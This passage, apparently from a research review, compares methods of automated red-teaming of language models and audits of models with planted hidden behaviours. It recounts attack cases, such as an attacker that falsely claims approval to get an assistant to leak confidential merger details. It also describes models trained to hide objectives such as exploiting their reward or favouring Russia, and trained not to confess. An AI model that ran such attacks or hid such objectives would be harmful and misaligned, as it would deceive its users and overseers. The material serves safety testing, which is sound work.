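Elder and colleagues counted 787 correct alerts from these scanners but only 23 separate vulnerabilities, or about 34 alerts per vulnerability. In the older study, similar scanning appeared to be by far the fastest method, finding 71 vulnerabilities per hour in OpenEMR. Elder and colleagues suspect that the older study counted each alert as a vulnerability, though they couldn't confirm this. Red teamers would similarly overstate their findings if they counted successful attacks instead of failure modes.

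### AI testers with known targets

Language models can now do much of this testing themselves, but recent studies mostly measure how well they reach targets that someone else has set. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models attack the same server 100 times each. The server had three planted flaws: a database open to SQL injection, a weak password for remote login, and a file service that let anyone read a list of credentials.

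Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite exploited all three flaws in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and the small open-weight model qwen2.5-coder in 25. These models are small or well behind current ones. Claude's figure is misleading because service outages cut short all 39 of its unsuccessful runs.

The other models missed flaws for different reasons. Qwen declared the job finished too early in 52 runs, usually after exploiting one or two services. GPT-4o-mini did the same in 21 runs and ran out of steps in another 23. In eight runs, Gemini gave up almost immediately because the server didn't respond to a basic check that it was online. The prompt named the types of service to attack and the tools to use, so finding all these flaws was part of the assigned task.

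Repeating the test makes up for much of this inconsistency. Qwen exploited the database in 44% of runs, so it would have a 94% chance of doing so at least once in five independent runs (1 − 0.56^5). A single run can therefore easily miss exploits that a tester is able to find.

The study provides little evidence about unlisted failures, because its automatic checks covered only the three planted flaws. The database belonged to Juice Shop, a practice application with many other deliberate flaws, and a model that found one of those would have received no credit. The program running the models also limited their exploration by instructing a model to move on if it spent three steps in a row attacking one service.

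Some models still did things the prompt hadn't suggested. In 57% of runs, qwen tried the credentials from the file service on the remote login, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%. Gemini was the most successful model overall but never tried this. It read the credentials in only 2% of runs because it could usually guess the weak password without them. Its success rate alone would not have shown that it almost never explored this route. Erdem cautions that qwen could see its entire history while the other models kept only their last few exchanges, so the difference may not reflect the models' abilities.

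Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, built a test for automated red-teaming services. They collected 10 real applications that use AI agents, including a coding assistant, a banking assistant and a home automation system, and wrote 46 scenarios. Each scenario fixes the attacker's goal and what the attacker may access. A separate program checks the application's records to see whether the attack achieved the goal. They connected four commercial or open-source services to these applications, but so far report only two runs, both with Promptfoo.

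In the successful run, Promptfoo posed as an ordinary employee in a company's group chat. Its goal was to get confidential details of a planned merger, which only a private agent could read. The chat's assistant first refused to fetch them. In the fourth message, Promptfoo claimed that the project lead had approved the request, and the assistant accepted this without checking. After the fifth message, the assistant asked the private agent for the bid limit, a contact and the deadline, and posted all three to the group.

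In the other run, Promptfoo sent ten messages but failed to make a coding assistant post a secret key in a discussion. The assistant refused to show the key, but it offered the key's length and part of a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. At the attacker's request, it also tried the key on a server the key wasn't meant for, and the server rejected it.

The check only searched the assistant's replies for known secret values, so it recorded none of this as a success. Sending a key to the wrong server may have been harmless here, since the server was part of the same private setup, but sending it to an outside server could have exposed it. This looks like an off-goal failure, or at least the beginning of one, that a person reading the log might want to investigate. The benchmark has a separate scenario for unauthorised network traffic in the same application, but that goal wasn't active in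 this run.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cover only the violations they specified. A full comparison of the four services would show which best achieves 46 known goals, but someone would also have to review the logs with a broader judge to learn which finds the most unlisted failures.

### Estimating the chance of something new

No comparison of methods can count the flaws that all of them missed. But the results of a single search do contain some information about what it has yet to find. Böhme's *STADS* applies a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during and after the Second World War. If n attempts have revealed f₁ types of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new type is about

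f₁ / n

This is because exactly f₁ of the n attempts in the log showed a type that none of the others did. If the attempts are independent and come from the same distribution, the next one should have roughly the same chance, f₁/n, of showing a new type.

Suppose 10,000 attempts on a chatbot reveal 40 types of failure, 12 of them exactly once. The estimated chance of a new type on the next attempt is 12/10,000, or 0.12%, so another 1,000 attempts should reveal about one new type. If every type had appeared several times, the estimate would be zero, but that would mean only that the chance is probably small.

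The estimate measures how often new types would appear, but not how many remain or how serious they are. A chance of 0.12% could come from one missing type that occurs in 0.12% of attempts, or from 1,200 types that each occur once in a million attempts. The count also excludes Heartbleed-like failures that the judge can't recognise.

The definition of a type matters just as much. In the study of AI testers, GPT-4o-mini went through 98 different sequences of attack stages in 100 runs. At least 96 of them must have occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new sequence in the next run was about 96% or 97%. The same runs gave an estimated chance of zero for a new flaw, because the checks recognised only three flaws and each had turned up dozens of times. Both estimates are correct, but the zero mostly reflects the limits of the checks, and the 96% exaggerates the variety because spending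 one more step on a stage creates a new sequence.

For a two-stage search, the most important limit is that the estimate applies only to the way the search draws its attempts. If the 10,000 attempts all pursued goals about making the chatbot insert text, the 0.12% applies to more attempts at those goals. It doesn't cover goals about medical advice or long conversations. Suppose a tester makes 500 attempts at these other goals and finds ten new types. New types then appeared in up to 2% of attempts, about 17 times the earlier estimate, though that estimate may have been accurate for the old goals.

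Like the formula, the estimate assumes fixed rates, which an attacker in training doesn't have. Coverage-guided fuzzers have the same problem, since they keep building on inputs that reached new code. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme et al., 2021) found that estimates designed for purely random testing can greatly understate the chance that such a fuzzer will still find something. A tester who stopped when the estimate looked low enough might have needed to search many times longer for the real chance to be that low. With an attacker in training, the estimate could be too low or too high. The attacker may be moving towards new failures, or it may have settled on one trick, in which case a low estimate mainly shows that it is no longer trying other attacks.

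## Searching without preset goals, and combining both methods

A fuzzer looks for crashes and code it hasn't run before. Single-stage red teaming instead needs a general judge and a measure of novelty, and both introduce their own biases.

### Rewarding unfamiliar attacks

Perez and colleagues trained an attacker whose reward didn't measure novelty. The reward was −log(1 − r) minus a penalty for drifting from the model the attacker started as, where r is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. With the lightest penalty, the attacker ended up asking about invisibility. With a heavier one, its questions were about as varied and as provocative as those of paid human testers. But the penalty keeps the attacker near its starting point and doesn't reward it for finding anything new.

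Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added such a reason. They train the attacker to maximise the average of

R(y) − βD − λ₀ log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x)

R(y) is the judge's score for the reply y, and D is the same kind of penalty for drifting. π(x) is the probability that the attacker would write attack x, so the third term favours attacks it seldom writes. The last two terms compare x with the attacks it has already written during training:

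B₁(x) = −Σ SelfBLEU(x, n)

B₂(x) = −Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′))

SelfBLEU measures how many n-word sequences the attack x shares with earlier attacks, and the first sum covers several values of n. The second sum covers every earlier attack x′. Because φ is an embedding, B₂ penalises attacks that repeat an earlier meaning in different words. The weights β and λ set how much each term counts.

As a simplified example, suppose a question about invisibility scores 0.9 with the judge, a question about petty theft scores 0.6, and each earlier question on the same topic lowers the reward by 0.05. After seven questions about invisibility, the next would get 0.55, less than the 0.6 for a first question about theft. The weights need tuning, because a large novelty reward can outweigh the reward for causing failures.

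The attacker was GPT-2, a small model from 2019. When the target was another copy of GPT-2 that continued film reviews, the curiosity-driven method elicited about as much toxic text as plain reinforcement learning, with more varied attacks. Against two targets trained to follow instructions, it elicited more toxic text and its attacks were again more varied. But when Beutel and colleagues tested the method and read its attacks, they found them rather uniform.

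Both novelty terms compare attacks, and varied attacks can still cause the same few failures. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, provide some evidence of this. They searched for failures of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, in six categories, including data leaks and misuse of tools. Their search had to keep its attacks varied and also had to find failures in most of the categories. They then removed each requirement in turn:

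| Requirements | Confirmed failures | Categories with a failure | Attack diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 47 | 6 of 6 | 0.81 |
| Categories only | 39 | 4 of 6 | 0.42 |
| Varied attacks only | 44 | 2 of 6 | 0.78 |

Without the category requirement, the attacks were almost as varied as before, but all 44 failures fell into two categories. Random prompts found five failures across four categories with the same number of queries. A short list of categories therefore made this search broader, as Padmakumar and colleagues would expect. The counts are small and come from a single target, and the search got no credit for failures outside the six categories.

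### What the general judge ignores

Perez and colleagues found the stranger's phone number through a search with a stated goal. They had a model write 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, then used a simple program that found numbers in 3,206 of the replies. Their single-stage search for offensive replies could have produced this failure many times without recording it.

A general judge can also mislabel a failure. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to avoid them, but none of the four examples they print looks toxic. In one, the chatbot tells the user that becoming a doctor isn't feasible because the user is a language model, and the classifier gives this reply a 94% chance of being toxic. In another, the chatbot says that college football isn't a real activity.

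These are mistakes by the judge, but the replies are absurd, and a developer would want to know about them. The search seems to have accidentally found a failure mode it wasn't targeting, which the success count alone would not have shown. Similarly, mislabelled alerts from security scanners led reviewers to other flaws.

### Searching for new behaviour

Researchers rewarded new behaviour before they rewarded new attacks. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved programs that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method scores each program by how close the robot gets to the goal, keeps the best ones, alters them slightly and repeats. In a maze with a dead end beside the goal, the robots get stuck in the dead end, because every way out first takes them further from the goal.

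Lehman and Stanley call such a problem deceptive, and compare it to a Chinese finger trap, where you have to push your fingers together before you can pull them out. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and scores a program by how much its behaviour differs from that of earlier programs. In the maze, behaviour meant the robot's final position. Once many robots have ended in the dead end, stopping there scores low, so the search spreads into the rest of the maze and eventually reaches the goal. Novelty search needed significantly fewer attempts than goal-directed search. In harder mazes, it nearly always succeeded, while goal-directed search almost always failed.

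Goals for red teaming can be deceptive too. If a chatbot reveals a secret only after a long, harmless conversation, the early messages show no obvious progress toward the attacker's goal. A search that ignores the goal might then reach it sooner. Unlike the argument about unlisted failures, this argument against preset goals applies even when the list is complete.

Another advantage of measuring behaviour is that thousands of different attacks can lead to the same reply, so a search that rewards new replies gets nothing for finding another wording that produces it. But a robot's final position is just two numbers, limited by the maze's walls, whereas almost every chatbot reply is new in some way. The search could be rewarded for a summary about tomatoes, then for one about onions. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and that decision can exclude failures just as a list of goals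 can.

Hong and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that rewards variety in the target's replies, and the earlier method produced less varied attacks. But they didn't measure which method found more kinds of failure, the comparison that matters for coverage.

### Grids that bring back the list

Quality-diversity search keeps the best attack of each kind rather than only the best overall. In MAP-Elites, a widely used version, the researcher first defines a grid in which each cell represents a kind of attack. In each round, the algorithm takes an attack from the grid, alters it, tries it on the target and works out which cell the new attack belongs in. The new attack takes that cell if it is empty or holds a weaker attack. Because an easy trick can take only its own cell, it can't displace other kinds of attack.

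According to *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), Rainbow Teaming applied this approach to language models in 2024, and such methods sort attacks by features like style and category of risk. Someone has to list those categories before the search starts. A category like "privacy" is much broader than the goal "gives out a stranger's number", so the search has more freedom within each category, but it has no place for a failure that fits none of them.

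Newer versions choose their grids differently. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell by the attacker's strategy and the way it encodes the text, which makes the results easier for people to sort but the search space smaller. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) tests models that grade mathematical reasoning. Its grid combines five ways of tampering with a solution, such as adding a confident but unjustified conclusion, with five strengths. According to the paper, filling all 25 cells doesn't cover everything someone could write. *Incremental Speciation* drops the grid and groups attacks by their text. That removes the need for a list, but brings back the problem that different attacks can cause the same failure.

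*Manifold of Failure* (2026) compares MAP-Elites with other methods, including PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly refines an attack, normally towards a stated request. The paper's "behavioral coverage" counts every grid cell a method reaches, even if the target behaved well there. With Llama-3-8B as the target, MAP-Elites reached 63% of the grid, PAIR 61% and random search 5%. With GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR reached 395 cells and MAP-Elites 227, but PAIR found serious failures in 73 cells, half as many as MAP-Elites (146).

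### Finding failures first and naming them afterwards

A search can also find failures first and list their types afterwards. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) did this with MultiMon, a system described in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*. They tested CLIP's text encoder, which turns a caption into numbers that an image generator then uses. If two captions mean different things but have almost the same numbers, the generator can't draw both correctly, so there must be an error even if nobody knows what kind.

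MultiMon searches a collection of captions for such pairs and uses a second encoder to check that their meanings differ. It gives 150 pairs to a language model and asks what types of mistake they have in common. It then tests each description by having a model write new pairs from it. With GPT-4, this method produced 14 types of failure, such as ignoring the difference between "a few" and "many". For 12 of them, CLIP also failed on at least half of the new pairs. When people checked the resulting images, they found errors for 80% of the pairs, compared with 20.5% for a baseline.

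In a side experiment, Tong and colleagues asked language models to name CLIP's failures without showing them any of the pairs, and the models named only 2 of the 14. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the weak thesis. Earlier researchers had already described some of the 14, such as text encoders' trouble with negation, so the models were omitting failures that people could state.

However, the comparison counts only how many of MultiMon's failures the models would have listed, not how many real failures a list would have contained that MultiMon missed. MultiMon certainly missed some, since each of its two caption collections revealed a failure that the other didn't (confusion about time in one, and about numbers in the other). The models are also from 2023, and a current model with a good prompt would probably name more than two.

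The same check could work on chatbots. If one user proposes putting all their savings into shares, another proposes selling every share they own, and the chatbot calls both plans brilliant, at least one reply is probably wrong. The check can find this problem even if nobody has listed flattery as a failure beforehand. But it catches only cases where the target treats different inputs alike, so it would miss an invented helpline number.

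Perez and colleagues also described failures after finding them. They sorted 18,444 questions that had drawn offensive replies into 100 groups of similar questions. In some groups, the chatbot went along with questions that had dubious premises, such as what it would steal. The grouping split one broad failure into more specific ones, but it included only questions whose replies the offensiveness classifier had flagged.

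### Audits of models with planted flaws

Because there is no complete list of failures, researchers can train a flaw into a model and see who finds it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have the hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found this objective without knowing beforehand what it was. People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead.

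Each of the 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team trained four models per behaviour by combining two methods of instilling it with two methods of training the model not to confess.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind current ones. It chatted with each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made up to ten guesses. A judge counted the run as a success if any guess captured the planted behaviour. The instructions didn't name the behaviour, but they said that it existed, was reproducible and might appear only with certain topics. They also ruled out ordinary refusals and garbled text. A tester with a new model has no such hints and can't be sure there is anything to find.

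The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. Its success rate rose to as much as 58.0% with tools that had a second model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, on a theme the investigator could suggest. These tools look like a good way to combine direction with variety, because the investigator can choose a theme after seeing earlier replies. But most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it. On the hardest group of models, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points.

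One of the other tools was close to a preset list of goals. Petri, an auditing program, ran 106 standard scenarios on each model, and the investigator could read summaries of the 50 strangest or most worrying conversations. Its success rate fell to 30.9%. The overall difference is small, but the behaviours it found were quite different:

| Planted behaviour | Ordinary chat | Chat plus Petri's scenarios |
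|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

These differences persisted over repeated runs, which is most of the evidence needed to call two searches biased relative to each other. However, the budgets weren't equal, because Petri's conversations were added to the investigator's own. The standard scenarios also focus on high-stakes sabotage and weren't meant to cover every worrying behaviour, so a more complete list might have done better.

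The losses occurred because investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as the others. Half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which investigators without the summaries almost never raised. They were still free to look elsewhere but mostly stopped doing so, a bit like the people who saw a shortened fault tree and forgot about the ignition.

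A search without preset goals can also find an unfamiliar failure that investigators then mislabel as a familiar one. One model grew more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy and got no credit.

Planted flaws can't test the strong thesis, because each of the 14 behaviours started as a written description. They can show which describable failures a search tends to miss. Even then, flaws that researchers deliberately train into a model may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

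### Judging every reply a second time

The easiest way to combine the two methods is to keep the goals and run a general judge over everything the target writes. Sheshadri and colleagues effectively did this when they had a language model scan 11,060 investigation transcripts for behaviours other than the planted one. It found that some models continued past the end of their reply and made up the user's next message. A more specific check then found this behaviour in 20.3% of the transcripts.

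The cause was a bug in the training data. In about 11% of the examples in one kind of training, the model was trained to imitate a user's message. The team corrected the data and retrained the models. Nobody had planted this off-goal failure, and a second judge found it in existing conversations.

The scan took little effort, but following up its results took more. The team took about 17,000 new samples to see whether other odd behaviours the judge had flagged would recur, and none recurred even 1% of the time. The scan was also incomplete, as later checks of three retrained models found further faults, such as stating a made-up size for the model.

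Perez and colleagues got a similar result with a narrower second judge. They had collected the chatbot's replies to their half a million ordinary questions to look for offensive language, and then searched the same replies for runs of 13 words copied from the training data. They found copied text in 1,709 replies without sending the chatbot any new questions. But the search required the training data, which outside testers rarely have.

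A second judge can't recover failures that training has made rare. Running it early in training, while the attacker is still weak, might therefore find more unlisted failures than running it only on the trained attacker's successful attacks. Nobody seems to have tried this.

### Turning accidents into goals

A system can also extend its list of goals by relabelling a failure it wasn't aiming for as a success at a new goal. The experiment with coloured objects did this with a version of hindsight experience replay, a reinforcement learning technique.

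In red teaming, the system would then try the new goal perhaps 20 times, and keep it if the failure came back.

In the earlier example, the phone-number failure turned up once in 2,000 attempts and the judge didn't flag it. Suppose it becomes goal number 101 and 30% of attempts at it succeed. Attempts at that goal alone would then produce the failure about once in 340 attempts overall, and the judge would flag it. This requires a general judge, a model to write the descriptions, and the repeat attempts. The system would also have to merge duplicates, or a chatbot that often swears would fill the list with goals about swearing.

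MultiMon's results suggest that this loop can work, since descriptions based on real failures could usually be used to produce more failures. The evidence for chatbots and agents is less direct. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attacks coding agents and records an explanation of why each attack worked, along with the evidence that would refute it. For example, one explanation is that several individually harmless edits can together remove a security check. The system must commit to an explanation before it writes the attack, and stores it as confirmed only after at least three tests support it.

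With one attempt at each new task, these explanations led to success 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best alternative. Every ten rounds, a separate critic looks for weak explanations and for areas the search has neglected. Removing the critic barely changed the success rate during the search (from 74.0% to 72.5%) but lowered the rate on new tasks by 17.8 percentage points. A search's success rate can therefore stay nearly the same even when its explanations become much less useful on new tasks.

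The harmful outcomes came from existing benchmarks. The system found new ways to cause them but couldn't add new outcomes. The critic could perhaps add some if it also checked the logs for harms that the benchmarks didn't define.

### Setting aside attacks without goals

The remaining option is to reserve part of the budget for attacks without a preset goal. In theory, this lets the search reach everything a restricted list rules out, as single steps did for the robot in the four rooms. This option needs a general judge and leaves fewer attempts for the listed goals.

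Using some attempts for attacks without goals usually lowers the chance of finding a listed failure only slightly, though the benefit is harder to predict. Suppose a listed failure occurs once in 2,000 attempts. A search with 10,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance of finding it. If 10% of those attempts go to attacks without goals, the chance is still 98.9%. For a failure that occurs once in 20,000 attempts, the chance drops from 39% to 36%.

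The results with Petri allow a rough estimate of the benefit of combining methods. An auditor who ran ordinary chat twice would have about a 46% chance of finding a model that agrees with users who are wrong, and would almost always find a model that protects animals. Running each method once would raise the first figure to 74% and lower the second only to 97%. These estimates assume that the runs are independent and that all four models with a given behaviour are equally hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues also highlighted these two behaviours because the contrast was large, so the usual benefit is probably smaller.

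Those results also suggest giving the reserved attempts to an attacker that hasn't seen the list of goals. Investigators with access to Petri's conversations mostly didn't explore, although they were free to. An attacker that has seen the list may also explore little, even when told to attack without a goal.

### Why success rates can't settle the question

A higher success rate does not show that one of these designs is better if the rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a new attack method with a success rate of 65% and an old one with 40%, and ask what would justify calling the new one better. They compare the problem to a medical trial in which doctors report how many patients survived two years on a new drug but three years on the old one. A higher survival rate for the new drug would not prove that it was better.

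Different sets of goals can produce exactly this gap even when there is no difference in skill. Suppose an attacker succeeds at easy goals 80% of the time and at hard goals 20% of the time. If three quarters of the goals on a list are easy, its success rate is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%. If one third are easy, the same attacker's success rate is 40%.

Retries have a similar effect. An attacker that succeeds in 20% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time, so a paper that reports the best of ten can't be compared with one that reports single attempts. Searches without preset goals don't even share a set of tasks, because each search generates its own.

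Using the same tasks isn't enough to make a comparison fair. Mao and colleagues gave every method the same tasks, judges and limits per attack, but their own system ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while the alternatives used Qwen-3.7-Max to write attacks during the search. Some of the 14-point difference may come from the models.

### A fair test

A fair test of whether choosing goals first causes bias would start with many target models, each with a planted flaw, plus some without one to reveal false alarms. The people who plant the flaws shouldn't write the goals or see them. The flaws should come from varied sources, such as incident reports and user complaints. If they all came from a standard taxonomy, a goal proposer using the same taxonomy would have an unfair advantage.

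Both searches would use the same attacker model and the same budget, which has to cover writing the goals and training the attacker. Neither search should use information about how many flaws there are or whether a particular model has any. AuditBench comes closest to this design in its use of planted flaws, and Wei and colleagues come closest in using equal numbers of queries, but neither study does both.

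Afterwards, one judge would check the pooled replies for each planted flaw, without knowing which search produced which reply. A broader judge would then look for any other flaws. The whole procedure would need to be repeated several times.

The researchers should score the two-stage search twice, first with its own per-goal judge and then with the shared judge. Failures that appear only in the second score are ones the search caused but its own judge did not count. Failures that the single-stage search found and the two-stage search never caused are a more serious loss. A third search that reserves 10% of its attempts for attacks without preset goals would show whether that share is enough to fix the problem.

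The number of different flaws matters more than the number of runs when comparing the two searches. Suppose that, out of 100 flaws, the single-stage search finds 25 that the two-stage search misses, and the two-stage search finds 10 that the single-stage search misses. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. With AuditBench's 14 flaws, the same proportions would mean about three or four against one or two, which could easily be chance, however many times the researchers repeated each run.

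Planted flaws would still favour lists of preset goals, because someone had to describe each flaw before planting it. The researchers could avoid this by damaging some models without deciding what should go wrong, for example by training them on data with random errors, as happened by accident in AuditBench. They would then need a search with perhaps a hundred times the budget to find out what had gone wrong in each model before they could score the other searches.
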